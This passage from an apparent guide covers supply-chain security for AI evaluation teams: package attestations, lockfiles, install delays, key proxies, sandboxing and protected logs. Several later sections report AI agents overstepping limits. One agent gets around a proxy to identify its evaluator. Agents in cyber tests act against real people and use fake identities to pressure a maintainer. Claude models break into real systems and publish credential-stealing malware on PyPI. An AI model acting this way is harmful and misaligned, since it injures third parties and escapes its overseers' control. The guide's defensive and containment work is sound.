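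A package published this way would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. A user who checked that name against the project's new address would have noticed the difference, but one who checked it against the old address would not. It is safer to compare the repository's permanent ID number, which Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds include.

Bloom Security reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the project successfully publishes with it. npm also rejects publishing requests from workflows that outsiders can start by commenting on a project, as it already did for the type of trigger involved in the TanStack attack.

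The flaw matters more if nobody looks at what a machine installs. Bloom Security estimates, from data on dozens of organisations, that AI coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The figure needs some caution because the company sells security products. But people can't examine that many attestations by hand, so an agent's installer needs to apply a rule automatically.

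npm has also introduced a way to hold a release until a maintainer approves it. Since September, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve such a release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. This answers one of Linsley's complaints, that trusted publishing involved no review of individual releases. It would help in a case like TanStack's only if the project's workflow had no permission to publish directly.

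The same update lets a package have several trusted-publishing arrangements, for example one for stable versions and another for test versions. Projects no longer need to keep an old token to publish test versions, but their users now have to know which workflow should have produced the version they are installing.

### Rebuilding a package independently

Someone else can also check a package by building it from the same public source code on separate machines and comparing the results. SLSA's reply recommends this as a complement to provenance. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have used the poisoned cache, so its files would have differed from those on npm.

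Rebuilding a package from source can also detect uploads made with stolen credentials. The malicious code in LiteLLM was not in the public source, so a rebuild could not have produced the same package. Many packages have no published attestations, and rebuilding works for those too.

An exact comparison requires a reproducible build, one that produces identical files every time. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time or use whichever version of a tool is newest. The files then differ even when nobody has done anything wrong, and a person has to decide whether the differences matter. Compiled packages such as numpy are generally harder to reproduce than packages that contain only Python code.

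If the files can't be identical, a team can still install the rebuilt copy instead of the one from the registry. The team then has to trust whoever rebuilt the package instead of the original project's build. Neither method detects malicious code that is already in the public source or in a dependency that the rebuild also downloads, because an honest rebuild will include it too.

Few teams could rebuild the several hundred packages in an evaluation environment. The best places to start are the evaluation harness, which computes the score, and the model gateway, which handles the keys. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, recommends a simpler check, which is to unpack the wheel and compare its contents with the tagged source code. For agent-framework, which contains very little code of its own, this comparison would have taken a few minutes and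 revealed the extra startup file.

Under SLSA, a trusted organisation can also check all the evidence about a package and sign a short summary saying whether it meets a stated standard. Users then check only that summary. This would suit evaluation teams, many of which use the same harness and would otherwise repeat the same checks, but they would have to agree on whom to trust.

### Which agent and evaluation projects publish attestations?

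Use of attestations varies between projects, and the public reports on several important ones describe how they upload packages but don't mention attestations. The upload method is still a good indication of whether a project has them, because PyPI accepts attestations only for packages uploaded through trusted publishing.

| Project | Reported publishing method | What follows for attestations |
|---|---|---|
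| **Inspect** (evaluation harness) | API token, as of July 2026 | None for files uploaded that way |
| **LiteLLM** (model gateway) | Stored token until the March attack, trusted publishing since | Possible for new releases, almost certainly absent from those before the attack |
| **any-llm** (model gateway) | Only trusted publishing | Likely |
| **Mastra** (agent framework) | Automated process on GitHub before the June attack | Likely if that process used trusted publishing |
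| **agent-framework** (agent framework) | Not stated in accounts of the attack | Unknown |
| **Guardrails AI** (output checker) | Release workflow on GitHub, upload method not stated | Unknown |

Based on the July evidence, users could not trace a copy of Inspect to the UK AI Security Institute's build through a PyPI attestation. This is the most important gap for safety testing because so many organisations use Inspect. Moving to trusted publishing would make such tracing possible. Projects can change how they publish at any time, so a team should check for an attestation on the PyPI page for the exact file it installs.

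LiteLLM had no attestations for its earlier versions when it was attacked. Its *Security Townhall Updates* says that the developers checked the previous 20 versions by hand, with a separate review by the company Veria Labs, and found no sign of compromise. Attestations would have quickly shown which of those versions came from the normal build, but the team would still have needed to look for malicious code in them. The developers planned to move to trusted publishing, and PyPI reports that both LiteLLM and telnyx have since done so.

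Mozilla.ai, which makes any-llm, says its maintainers hold no PyPI tokens, but it overstates the protection this gives. It claims that a compromised developer account therefore cannot be used to publish a malicious package. The attackers on TanStack and Red Hat did not need to steal a token, because they got the projects' own workflows to publish for them. Mozilla.ai also offers any-llm as a replacement for LiteLLM, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference. A team that switches gateways for this protection should still check how the new project protects its release workflow and who can change it.

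## Deciding which versions to install and when

TanStack's malicious releases would have passed even a careful check of who built them. A team that waited a few days before installing any new release would probably have avoided them, because outsiders reported the packages within an hour. Five common rules about versions and timing can protect a team before anyone has recognised a release as malicious.

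| Choice | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact pin** | New malicious versions of the named package | Someone has to approve every update | Transitive dependencies can still change |
| **Lockfile with hashes** | Any unplanned change to any listed package | Known flaws accumulate unless the team updates regularly | The team regenerates the lockfile while a malicious release is online |
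| **Release-age delay** | Malicious releases that the registry removes before the delay ends | Fixes arrive late | The malicious code stays hidden for longer, or an installation bypasses the setting |
| **Private mirror** | Direct downloads from the public registry | A server to run and protect | The mirror copies new releases at once, or keeps a poisoned copy after the registry has removed the original |
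| **Blocking install-time code** | Malware that runs during installation | Some genuine packages stop working | The malware runs later, when a program starts |

A lockfile and a release-age delay work well together. The lockfile pins the versions the team installs today, and the delay keeps recent releases out of the lockfile at the next update.

### Pins and lockfiles

An exact pin restricts the installer to one version of a package. It would have protected the many LiteLLM users whose installers fetched the newest version, but it covers only the package it names. Users who pinned agent-framework still received the newest compatible releases of its related packages with each fresh installation.

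Version ranges can also mislead a reviewer. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the poisoned Mastra packages required version 1.11.21 of the fake date library or any compatible later version. A developer who looked up 1.11.21 would have found the harmless first version, but npm installed 1.11.22, which contained the malware.

A lockfile closes this gap because it also lists transitive dependencies. In *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, Corneci (2026) calls lockfiles the deciding factor in who was exposed. Teams that installed strictly from a lockfile made before the attack did not get the malicious release, but teams that had no lockfile, or regenerated theirs during the attack, could have.

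PyPI warns that a list of package names and version numbers is not a secure lockfile, because it lacks hashes. One version of a package can consist of several files for different machines, and a faulty mirror could supply a different file under the same name. The installer can detect the wrong file by checking its hash against the one in the lockfile.

Lockfiles are important for Inspect because it accepts almost any later version of its dependencies. Without one, two teams that install the same version of Inspect a month apart will probably run different code.

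The tools used in a build need to be pinned too. A GitHub workflow often refers to an outside tool by a tag, a label that the tool's owner can move to different code. The attackers who compromised Trivy moved such tags. Schneider points out in *Dependency cooldowns* that a delay alone cannot help against this, because the attacker does not publish a new version. Pinning the tool to an exact commit, one fixed state of its source code, does help.

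### Release-age delays

A release-age delay, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. William Woodruff made the case for these delays in November 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes his argument that they work in practice, although they won't stop every attacker. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten supply-chain attacks Woodruff examined were over in less than a week.

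Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added a delay within six months, and the three main Python installers, pip, uv and Poetry, now have one too. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, waits three days by default.

The setting is easy to bypass by accident. Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* gives the example of a developer who sets a delay in a project file and then installs LiteLLM once by hand outside the project, where the delay does not apply. PyPI therefore recommends setting the delay for the whole machine.

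Install delays have other, less obvious gaps. Some registries do not provide upload dates, so the installer cannot work out a package's age. For GitHub workflow tools, Dependabot measures a release's age from the date of the underlying commit. Nesbitt notes that a tool released yesterday from a 100-day-old commit would pass a seven-day delay.

Introducing a delay is modest work for a small company. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes how the security company introduced a one-week delay on new package versions across its code. The engineer in charge had to raise the minimum version of the installer, exempt internal packages and find every project without a delay. One service went down for a few minutes, but the cause was a switch to a different installer at the same time.

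### One, three or seven days?

The table shows how long malicious releases from 2026 stayed online and how many hours after their removal each delay would have ended. It assumes that a team's installer takes each new release as soon as the delay allows.

| Malicious release | Time online | Spare hours, one-day delay | Spare hours, three-day delay | Spare hours, seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
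| **agent-framework 1.26.2** | 8 min | 23.9 | 71.9 | 167.9 |
| **agent-framework 1.26.1** | 31 min | 23.5 | 71.5 | 167.5 |
| **LiteLLM** | 2 h 32 min | 21.5 | 69.5 | 165.5 |
| **Axios** | About 3 h | About 21 | About 69 | About 165 |
| **telnyx** | 3 h 42 min | 20.3 | 68.3 | 164.3 |
| **Mastra's fake date library** | Under 23 h | Over 1 | Over 49 | Over 145 |
| **Guardrails AI** | Under 30 h | Uncertain | Over 42 | Over 138 |

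The Axios figure comes from Heffner's *Patch Fast, Let It Bake*. The last two rows are upper limits calculated from dates. Corneci reports that npm removed the fake date library on 17 June, the day the malicious version appeared. Gurucul, a security company, says PyPI quarantined Guardrails AI on 12 May, the day after the upload in Pacific time. Researchers had identified that release within about two hours, so it was probably online for much less than 30 hours. TanStack is not included because no removal time was available.

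A three-day delay would have blocked all seven with more than 40 hours to spare. A one-day delay would have blocked at least six, but it leaves little time for a slow weekend response. These were also mostly well-known packages that several companies scan, so a malicious release of an obscure one might stay available longer. Seven days is a sensible default for an evaluation team, which seldom needs a new feature the week it comes out.

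### The xz Utils backdoor

A delay only works against attacks that are discovered quickly, as all the attacks in the table were. The best-known exception is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a trusted maintainer, and then hid the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released on 24 February and 9 March 2024. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard service for remote login.

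Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because SSH logins on a test machine were about half a second slower than usual. He disclosed it on 29 March, 34 days after version 5.6.0 was released. A seven-day delay before installing would have ended on 2 March, leaving users exposed for 27 days. A lockfile would have recorded the backdoored version with a valid hash.

A delay set in pip or npm would not have applied to xz Utils, because Linux distributions deliver it, and an evaluation team would have received it inside a container image. The backdoored versions reached testing and development editions of several distributions, but not the stable editions of Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which take new software much more slowly. A team that bases its container images on a stable edition therefore gets a long delay that the distribution maintains. Waiting that long for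 agent packages would be impractical, since they change every few days.

The case supports part of the criticism in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), which accepts that delays are easy but doubts that they solve the problem of malicious dependencies. Delays work well against hurried attackers, who were responsible for nearly everything in the table, but poorly against a patient insider.

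### How OpenAI was caught twice

OpenAI's experience in spring 2026 shows the difference between deciding to delay installing new versions and having that delay in place on every machine. The first incident began on 31 March, when attackers added malicious code to Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The process had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT application look genuine.

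OpenAI concluded from the order in which the steps ran that the malware probably had not obtained the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, and Mac users had until 8 May to update. OpenAI traced the incident to two settings in the signing process. The process referred to one outside component by a movable tag instead of an exact commit, and it did not make new packages wait for a set time after release before installing them.

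OpenAI then sped up its phased rollout of release-age delays and other protections across the company. The TanStack attack came on 11 May, three days after the Axios deadline. Two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings and downloaded the malware. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the settings would have prevented the download.

The malware used the two employees' access to reach some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials. The affected repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensics company.

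OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates again, and Mac users got a second deadline, 12 June, five weeks after the first. OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate immediately because that could have blocked genuine copies of its applications. In the meantime, it stopped Apple's approval process from accepting new software signed with the old certificate, so macOS would block fake applications by default.

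OpenAI reported two days after the attack that it had found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials, accessed customer data or altered its software. This is the company's own account, and an investigation is seldom complete that soon.

The new protections also included software to check package provenance, but it would probably have accepted the TanStack releases, so the delay was more useful in this case. Six weeks had passed since the Axios attack. A team that cannot cover every machine at once should start with build platforms and with people who have access to signing keys or publishing credentials.

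### When waiting is the greater danger

Waiting to install new versions delays security fixes as well as malware. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the internet run code on it without logging in. The public warning came out at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the attacks that followed on decoy servers the security company had set up. The first attempt to use the flaw came at 16:04 the next day, almost exactly 20 hours after the warning. Nobody had published a working attack, so the attackers probably built theirs from the warning. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first successful theft of sensitive data at just under 25 hours after the warning.

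If the fixed version had come out together with the warning, a three-day delay without exemptions would have left a server vulnerable for 52 hours after the first attempted attack, and a seven-day delay would have left it vulnerable for 148 hours. These figures apply to servers that strangers can reach. A copy of Langflow on a closed network was much safer, and Sysdig advises anyone who cannot update immediately to restrict access to the server.

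Delays are often not the main obstacle to a quick repair. Sysdig puts organisations' median time to install a fix at about 20 days, far longer than any delay in the table. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it benefits from pessimism about patching, but a team that takes three weeks to update loses more time to other causes than to a seven-day rule.

#### Exempting a security fix

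Dependabot and Renovate, another update service, skip the delay for security updates by default. They identify these updates from published warnings about the version in use. People who install packages by hand can override the delay in pip or uv for a single installation.

An exemption from the delay should be as narrow as possible. Semgrep exempted one package up to a fixed date, which let it install the version it needed while still delaying anything newer. A permanent exemption would also let in any later malicious release, perhaps long after people had forgotten why the exemption was made.

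The team should confirm the fix from a source other than the release notes, because an attacker who can publish a malicious version can also describe it as an urgent fix. A warning in a public vulnerability database that names the fixed version is better evidence. The team should then check the new version's attestation and its changes, since few others have had time to look at it.

Semgrep lets its developers manage their own exemptions from the delay because it considers the delay a safe default rather than a rigid rule. That is reasonable for most software, but a second person should approve exemptions for an evaluation harness or a model gateway, where one bad release exposes every score or every key.

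### Does somebody else have to be hacked first?

Paterson objects that delays work by free-riding on people who install new releases immediately. Some of those people get hacked, which alerts everyone else to the malware. If everybody waited seven days, people would just discover the malware seven days later.

The usual reply is that automated scanners find malicious releases whether or not anyone installs them. The 2026 cases mostly support this. Automated monitoring caught the Mastra and agent-framework releases, and Heffner reports that the security company Socket flagged the malicious Axios release about six minutes after it appeared.

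The LiteLLM attack complicates the case for waiting to install new releases, because a victim found the malware when it crashed his computer. PyPI also received 13 reports from users. If everyone had waited, that crash would have happened days later. Scanners might have caught the release in the meantime, but it isn't clear from the public record whether they would have.

Paterson proposes moving the delay to the registry. Developers would upload a release as they do now, and the registry would hold it for some days before anyone could install it. During that time, scanners could examine the release, and the project's maintainers would get a notice that it was pending. For LiteLLM and Mastra, where someone published without the project's knowledge, that notice might have been enough to stop the release. Debian already does something similar, holding packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter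 its testing edition.

This design is better because it also protects people who have never heard of delays. But it would hold up every urgent fix unless registry staff could expedite some, and PyPI receives thousands of files a day. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review. Until a registry adopts this design, a team that doesn't use its own delay makes itself less safe and does little to help others.

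### Mirrors and install-time code

A private mirror lets one organisation do much of what Paterson proposes. The organisation's machines download packages from its own server, which applies the delay before releasing anything. Likhith describes a commercial service of this kind from the security company StepSecurity. Unlike settings on each computer, a mirror also protects computers that nobody remembered to configure, provided they cannot reach the public registry directly.

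Semgrep exempts its whole private registry from the delay because its developers need each other's code immediately. It warns other organisations to be careful about doing the same if their private registry also copies public packages, since the exemption would then cover those too. Keeping internal and public packages on separate servers avoids the problem.

Blocking install-time code would have stopped only one of the four attacks on agent software, the one on Mastra. The malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework ran after installation, and Gurucul found that the malicious code in Guardrails AI ran when an application imported the library.

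Corneci still recommends switching off npm's install scripts and allowing them only for packages that need them. For Python, the nearest equivalent is to accept only wheels, which need no build step. Some packages have no suitable wheel, so the team would have to build those itself in a separate environment.

### Coding agents that install packages

These rules assume that a person decides when to install something. A coding agent may install a package halfway through a task because an error message mentioned it, and a delay set in a project file doesn't cover that kind of one-off installation. Bloom Security estimates that agents install packages several times a day on a developer's machine.

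Semgrep added guidance on install delays to its coding agents' instruction file and found that this made the use of delays more consistent. It also found that the models' knowledge of delays was often out of date, so its automated process first looks up the installer's current documentation. Such instructions are useful for routine work, but they do not enforce anything. Paterson, who runs a public store of notes for AI agents, thinks it would be madness to rely on asking a model to be careful with recent uploads.

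An agent that can edit the project's settings can also remove the delay, for instance to get past an installation error. The delay should therefore be set somewhere the agent cannot change, such as a package mirror. This works only if the agent cannot download packages directly from PyPI or npm.

A delay is less useful against a package that was malicious from the start. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait. For an evaluation, the mirror could offer only packages on an approved list. This restricts the agent, so the evaluators need to decide whether choosing packages freely is part of the ability they are testing.

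### Evaluations that have to stay comparable

Unlike most developers, evaluators often need to compare results over time, which gives them a reason to keep old versions. If the Lighthouse team tests one model in March and another in September, a difference in the scores could come from the models or from six months of changes to the software. Using the March lockfile for both tests removes most of the software differences.

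If the team has no lockfile from March, it can tell the installer to ignore everything published after a fixed date. Nesbitt distinguishes this from a seven-day delay, whose cutoff moves forward each day, so repeated installs can give different versions. pip, uv and npm accept fixed dates, while pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno accept only a moving delay. Even with a fixed date, the installer cannot retrieve a version that its developers have since deleted, so the team should also save copies of the packages.

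Old versions of software lack later fixes. A copy of Inspect from March could still contain scorer bugs that the developers fixed only in the autumn. It might also contain security flaws that attackers have since learned to exploit. The team should run an old environment only if it holds no valuable keys.

If a correction affects scoring, the team can apply the old and new scorers to the saved answers from both models to see how much of the difference comes from the scorer, without running the agents again. If the correction changes the tools or how the harness calls the model, the team has to repeat the March test with the new version.

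A smaller problem with a release-age delay is that it also holds back corrections to scorers. Inspect released a new version about every two days in October, so a team with a seven-day delay would normally be about three versions behind. Scorer corrections are usually not security fixes, so Dependabot would not exempt them from the delay. Someone on the team needs to read the harness's changelog and let these corrections through by hand.

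## Limiting what a poisoned package can reach

Lockfiles, install delays and attestations make a team less likely to install a malicious package. If one runs anyway, the damage depends on which keys it can read, which computers it can contact and which files it can change. In many evaluations it can reach nearly everything that matters, because it runs in the harness, outside the sandbox that contains the tested model.

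### What an evaluation sandbox leaves out

In Inspect, the code for tools, agents and scorers runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work that this code sends to the sandbox runs in the container, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*. The design is deliberate. The institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so that everything inside happens at Inspect's request. This protects the harness from the agent, but it does not contain a poisoned package that runs in the harness itself.

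Inspect's default network restriction also applies only to the Docker container it creates. The container has no network access, but Inspect itself and its dependencies can still reach the internet. If a team writes its own Docker Compose configuration, that file completely replaces Inspect's version, and Docker then allows outbound connections unless the team adds the restriction again.

Moving the sandbox to the cloud still leaves the evaluation process exposed to a poisoned package. With Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, each test item runs on a cloud provider's machines, but the Inspect process stays on the researcher's own computer, which may hold far more than evaluation keys. Everyday agents can have the same weakness. OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default, and its main process stays on the host even when the user turns the sandbox on.

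In the Lighthouse example, the agent installs quickpress inside the container. If quickpress were malicious, it could spoil a run or mislead the agent, but it should find no model key there. Since 14 October 2026, Inspect has also blocked containers from writing to host folders unless the team explicitly allows it. The harness itself depends on plaintable, so a malicious version of that package would run alongside the keys, the test data and the results.

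The harness therefore needs its own boundary, starting with a dedicated machine and a user account with no access to anything else. The measures below reduce what that machine holds and what it can do.

### Short-lived, narrowly scoped keys

An ordinary API key works from anywhere until someone revokes it, often for every model the account can use. Attackers who stole one of METR's model keys in 2026 used about $600,000 worth of AI credits, according to GajShield. A poisoned package carrying a credential stealer could have taken the same key, though that theft did not involve one. A low spending limit would have reduced the loss in either case.

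An expiry time on its publishing token would probably have helped LiteLLM. The attackers may have held the token for up to five days before they used it. A token that lasted 15 minutes would have expired by then, unless they had stolen it just before the upload.

Token expiry does little against malicious code that is still running on the machine. The TanStack attackers used a short-lived token immediately, and the agent-framework stealer tried to request new ones. A token's scope matters as much as its lifetime. A thief gains little from a valid token that can call only two models and write to only one folder.

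METR gives its harness a short-lived login token belonging to the person who started the run, never a provider's API key. METR's *Security* describes a similar approach to files, which people download through short-lived links.

These keys cost little but take some work to use. An agent run can last longer than its token, so the harness has to be able to renew the token, and malicious code in the harness could renew it too. METR also requires researchers to declare in advance every model an evaluation may call, including graders, monitors and fallbacks. This is easy for a finished evaluation but a nuisance for someone still trying out different graders.

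Sharing a token also limits how narrow its scope can be. All the tasks in one METR batch use the same token, so either every task can use tools that run on the provider's servers or none can. A team that needs such a tool for one test should run that test separately.

### A proxy that holds the provider keys

A proxy here is a model gateway that runs on its own machine. The harness sends each request with a temporary token. The proxy checks the token, adds the real provider key and forwards the request. In METR's version, the agent's sandbox has neither a model key nor the proxy's address.

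A model proxy that issued temporary tokens would have reduced the theft from users of agent-framework, because the stealer would have found a temporary token instead of an OpenAI key. If the proxy had accepted connections only from the internal network, the thief could not have used that token outside it. The stealer could still have taken cloud passwords and Hugging Face keys, because a model proxy covers only calls to models.

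However, a poisoned release of the proxy's own software, such as LiteLLM's in March, could expose every provider key at once, so the proxy machine should run as few packages as possible, all installed from a lockfile.

A proxy can also reveal more than its owners intend. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute describes asking a sandboxed OpenClaw agent to find out all it could about its surroundings. One request to an internal service returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. A malicious package could have made the same request. A proxy can prevent this by showing each run only the models that run has declared.

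The institute then added a proxy that showed the agent only dummy keys and addresses. The agent bypassed it by connecting directly to other services, and identified the institute from those services' security certificates. A proxy hides information reliably only if the network blocks every other route.

The UK AI Security Institute says its layer between researchers and model providers gives it audit records and cost control without slowing research. That is plausible once such a proxy is in place. METR's proxy, for example, accepts requests in each provider's own format, so researchers don't have to rewrite much code. But somebody has to maintain the server, and every evaluation stops when the server fails.

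### Outbound traffic limited to named hosts

Of the measures in this section, a firewall that let the harness contact only a short list of named hosts would have done the most against the attacks of 2026. It would have blocked the transfers of stolen keys to webhook.site and to the address that imitated LiteLLM's, even though the malware had already read the keys. It would probably also have cut off the remote control that Mastra's attackers relied on.

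The list should contain exact names, since a rule that accepted anything resembling LiteLLM's address might have let the stolen data through.

METR strictly limits the agent's sandbox but leaves the harness's outbound traffic open, because the harness has to reach the proxy and install packages. A team can avoid installing packages during a run by building them into a container image beforehand. The harness can then start with access to only the proxy, the log storage and any outside service the test uses. Every package change requires rebuilding the image, which is tedious while a test is still in development. A team could reasonably develop on a machine with open network access and no valuable keys, then use the restricted machine for results that matter.

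Sandboxed code can sometimes reach the internet through a host it is allowed to contact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that did this through the package service their sandboxes were allowed to use. OpenAI then built controls meant to stop any single compromised service from giving such access. A private package mirror therefore needs its own limits on what it can contact.

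The restrictions seem to interfere little with individual tests. METR reports that most tasks run unchanged at its strict level, which removes special privileges from containers and overrides the task's own network settings.

Applying such limits across a whole company takes much more work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, for which the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers and paused most new features. As a result, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The drive covered far more than network rules, so these figures are a poor guide to the effort a small evaluation team would need.

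### Scoring on a separate machine

The main purpose of separate scoring is to make scores harder to falsify. It can also keep a grader's key off the machine that runs the agent, but it would have prevented almost none of the thefts in 2026.

Inspect already lets a team run an evaluation without scoring it and score the saved log later, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains. The scored version goes into a new file by default, so the original remains. The tested model doesn't have to answer again when the scorer changes, which saves time and money. To keep the correct answers off the machine that runs the evaluation, the team has to leave them out of the dataset and supply them only at the scoring stage.

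A log from a compromised machine could compromise the machine that scores it. In *inspect score*, the institute warns users to re-score only logs they trust, because the process runs code named in the log and uses the model address recorded there. Two releases in late October reduced this danger. Inspect no longer imports a scorer file just because it is named in a log, and it now prints what it loads from the log. The team should still specify its own scorer and grading model rather than rely on the log for them.

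To avoid installing the same poisoned package on both machines, the team could give the scoring machine an older lockfile or, for a simple comparison of answers, a short script that doesn't need Inspect. Either way, the team would have a second environment to maintain.

Some scorers can't work from an ordinary log. Lighthouse has to check which files remain in the container after the agent finishes, but Inspect normally removes the container at the end of the task. The harness could first save a list of the remaining files and their hashes for the scoring machine. A poisoned harness could falsify that list, so the team would still need evidence from outside the harness.

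### Append-only logs

An append-only log accepts new records but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Inspect can overwrite a log with a scored version or replace earlier scores, so this protection has to come from the storage. Because the harness also updates its log during a run, the simplest arrangement is storage that keeps every earlier version and does not let the harness delete any.

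Such logs don't prevent theft, but they help establish what happened. The Guardrails AI maintainers had no way to see whether the malware had contacted the attacker's server, but a user with a protected record of outbound connections could have checked.

A poisoned harness can still write a false entry, which the storage will preserve and signing the log wouldn't correct. The team needs a second record from another machine. Straiker, a security company, collects evidence from outside the test environment about the network, the host and credential use. It keeps its records in sequence so that gaps and substitutions show up, and it treats missing records as a warning.

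Inspect users have an easier option. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, Inspect has recorded the provider's ID for each model request since 6 October. If the proxy also records these IDs, the team can compare the two lists and investigate any request that appears in only one.

Append-only storage hardly slows research, but it costs more because data accumulates. It also makes some mistakes harder to fix. If a run writes an API key or personal data to the log, the team can't remove it until the retention period ends.

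### Lighthouse with the separations in place

The table applies these measures to Lighthouse, assuming that the team now tests a model on a provider's servers.

| Part | What it holds | What it may contact | What a poisoned package there could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's container** | Practice files and the agent's tools | The team's package mirror | Spoil or steer individual runs |
| **Harness** | Tasks and a temporary token | Proxy, log storage and the ticket-search tool server | Write false records, or misuse the permitted models while it can renew the token |
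| **Proxy** | Provider keys | Model providers | Misuse every key, or read and change model replies |
| **Scoring machine** | Lists of protected files, scorer and a separate token | Log storage, and the proxy for the grading model | Falsify scores |
| **Log storage** | Every version of every log | Nothing outside the team's network | Damage the records, if it gains control of the storage itself |

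A small team that can't run all of this should start with outbound limits and a proxy if theft is its main concern. If other people will rely on its results, it should add separate scoring and protected logs, because a poisoned package in the harness can change a score without an internet connection.

### Why agents are harder to contain

A typical server program contacts a few known hosts and reads a few known files, so strict rules rarely interfere with its work. An agent decides what it needs as it works. The UK AI Security Institute says it is hard to predict which tools a model will use in a complex task. Many of its evaluations also depend on services it does not control, because the agent has to read documentation, work with code repositories or use third-party tools.

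A coding agent may need to read source code, run commands, install packages and publish changes, which is much the same access a credential thief wants. Suspicious behaviour is also harder to recognise in an agent. If a database server suddenly contacts an unfamiliar website, something is probably wrong, but an agent doing research may contact dozens.

Giving agents broad access during an evaluation can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, the kind of shared code that evaluations depend on, and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused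 the change.

The institute now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer network controls into its cybersecurity tests. But a capable human attacker would have internet access, so a test that restricts it may underestimate what a model can do. If the team knows which tools a test needs, it can put them on a local mirror. For agents that need to work on real code, Straiker recommends having a separate service issue short-lived credentials for a single repository. The agent can then have wide freedom inside its container, because the container holds little worth stealing.

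### A test that put malware on PyPI

In Anthropic's case, a malicious package did reach the public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag tests built by an outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of the test environment.

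In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and that 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The code took credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

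Containment failed at both Anthropic and the security company. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have exposed the problem. The security company ran unknown code on a machine with access to credentials that worked elsewhere. A malware scanner has to examine new releases quickly, so it can't rely on a release-age delay and needs strict isolation instead.

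Anthropic also found the model's behaviour reckless, but it believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its rules for cybersecurity tests now require a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the keys kept outside the environment, and evaluators should verify this set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and use a live monitor to stop any run that exceeds its permitted limits.

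An Inspect user can check that the container is cut off from the internet by trying to reach an outside website from inside it and confirming that the attempt fails. Running the same test on the harness machine is just as important, because the container's settings don't apply there. Both checks take minutes. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It paused internal evaluations only briefly, but did not report that external tests had resumed until 31 August.

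Anthropic found these incidents by searching old transcripts. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, found three incidents but missed some transcripts, and these included a fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident happened in January and was found in August, so a team that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

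## Producing evaluation results that others can check

Separate scoring and protected logs help a team trust its own evaluation. An outsider usually sees only the published score and can't tell whether a poisoned package, or the team itself, has changed it. Evaluators can make the score easier to check by publishing a detailed record of the run and letting someone else re-score the stored answers. They can also run the test on hardware that proves which code it ran.

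### What a run record contains

A run record identifies everything that could have affected the score, in enough detail for another team to set up the same test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that scores are comparable only if evaluators fix and disclose the operating-system image, the application versions and the packages that connect the model to its tools.

Someone can tamper with files without changing their names or version numbers, so the record also needs hashes. The table shows a record for the Lighthouse example beside what an ordinary Inspect log already contains, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*.

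| Part of the run | What the Lighthouse team should record | What an Inspect log contains |
|---|---|---|
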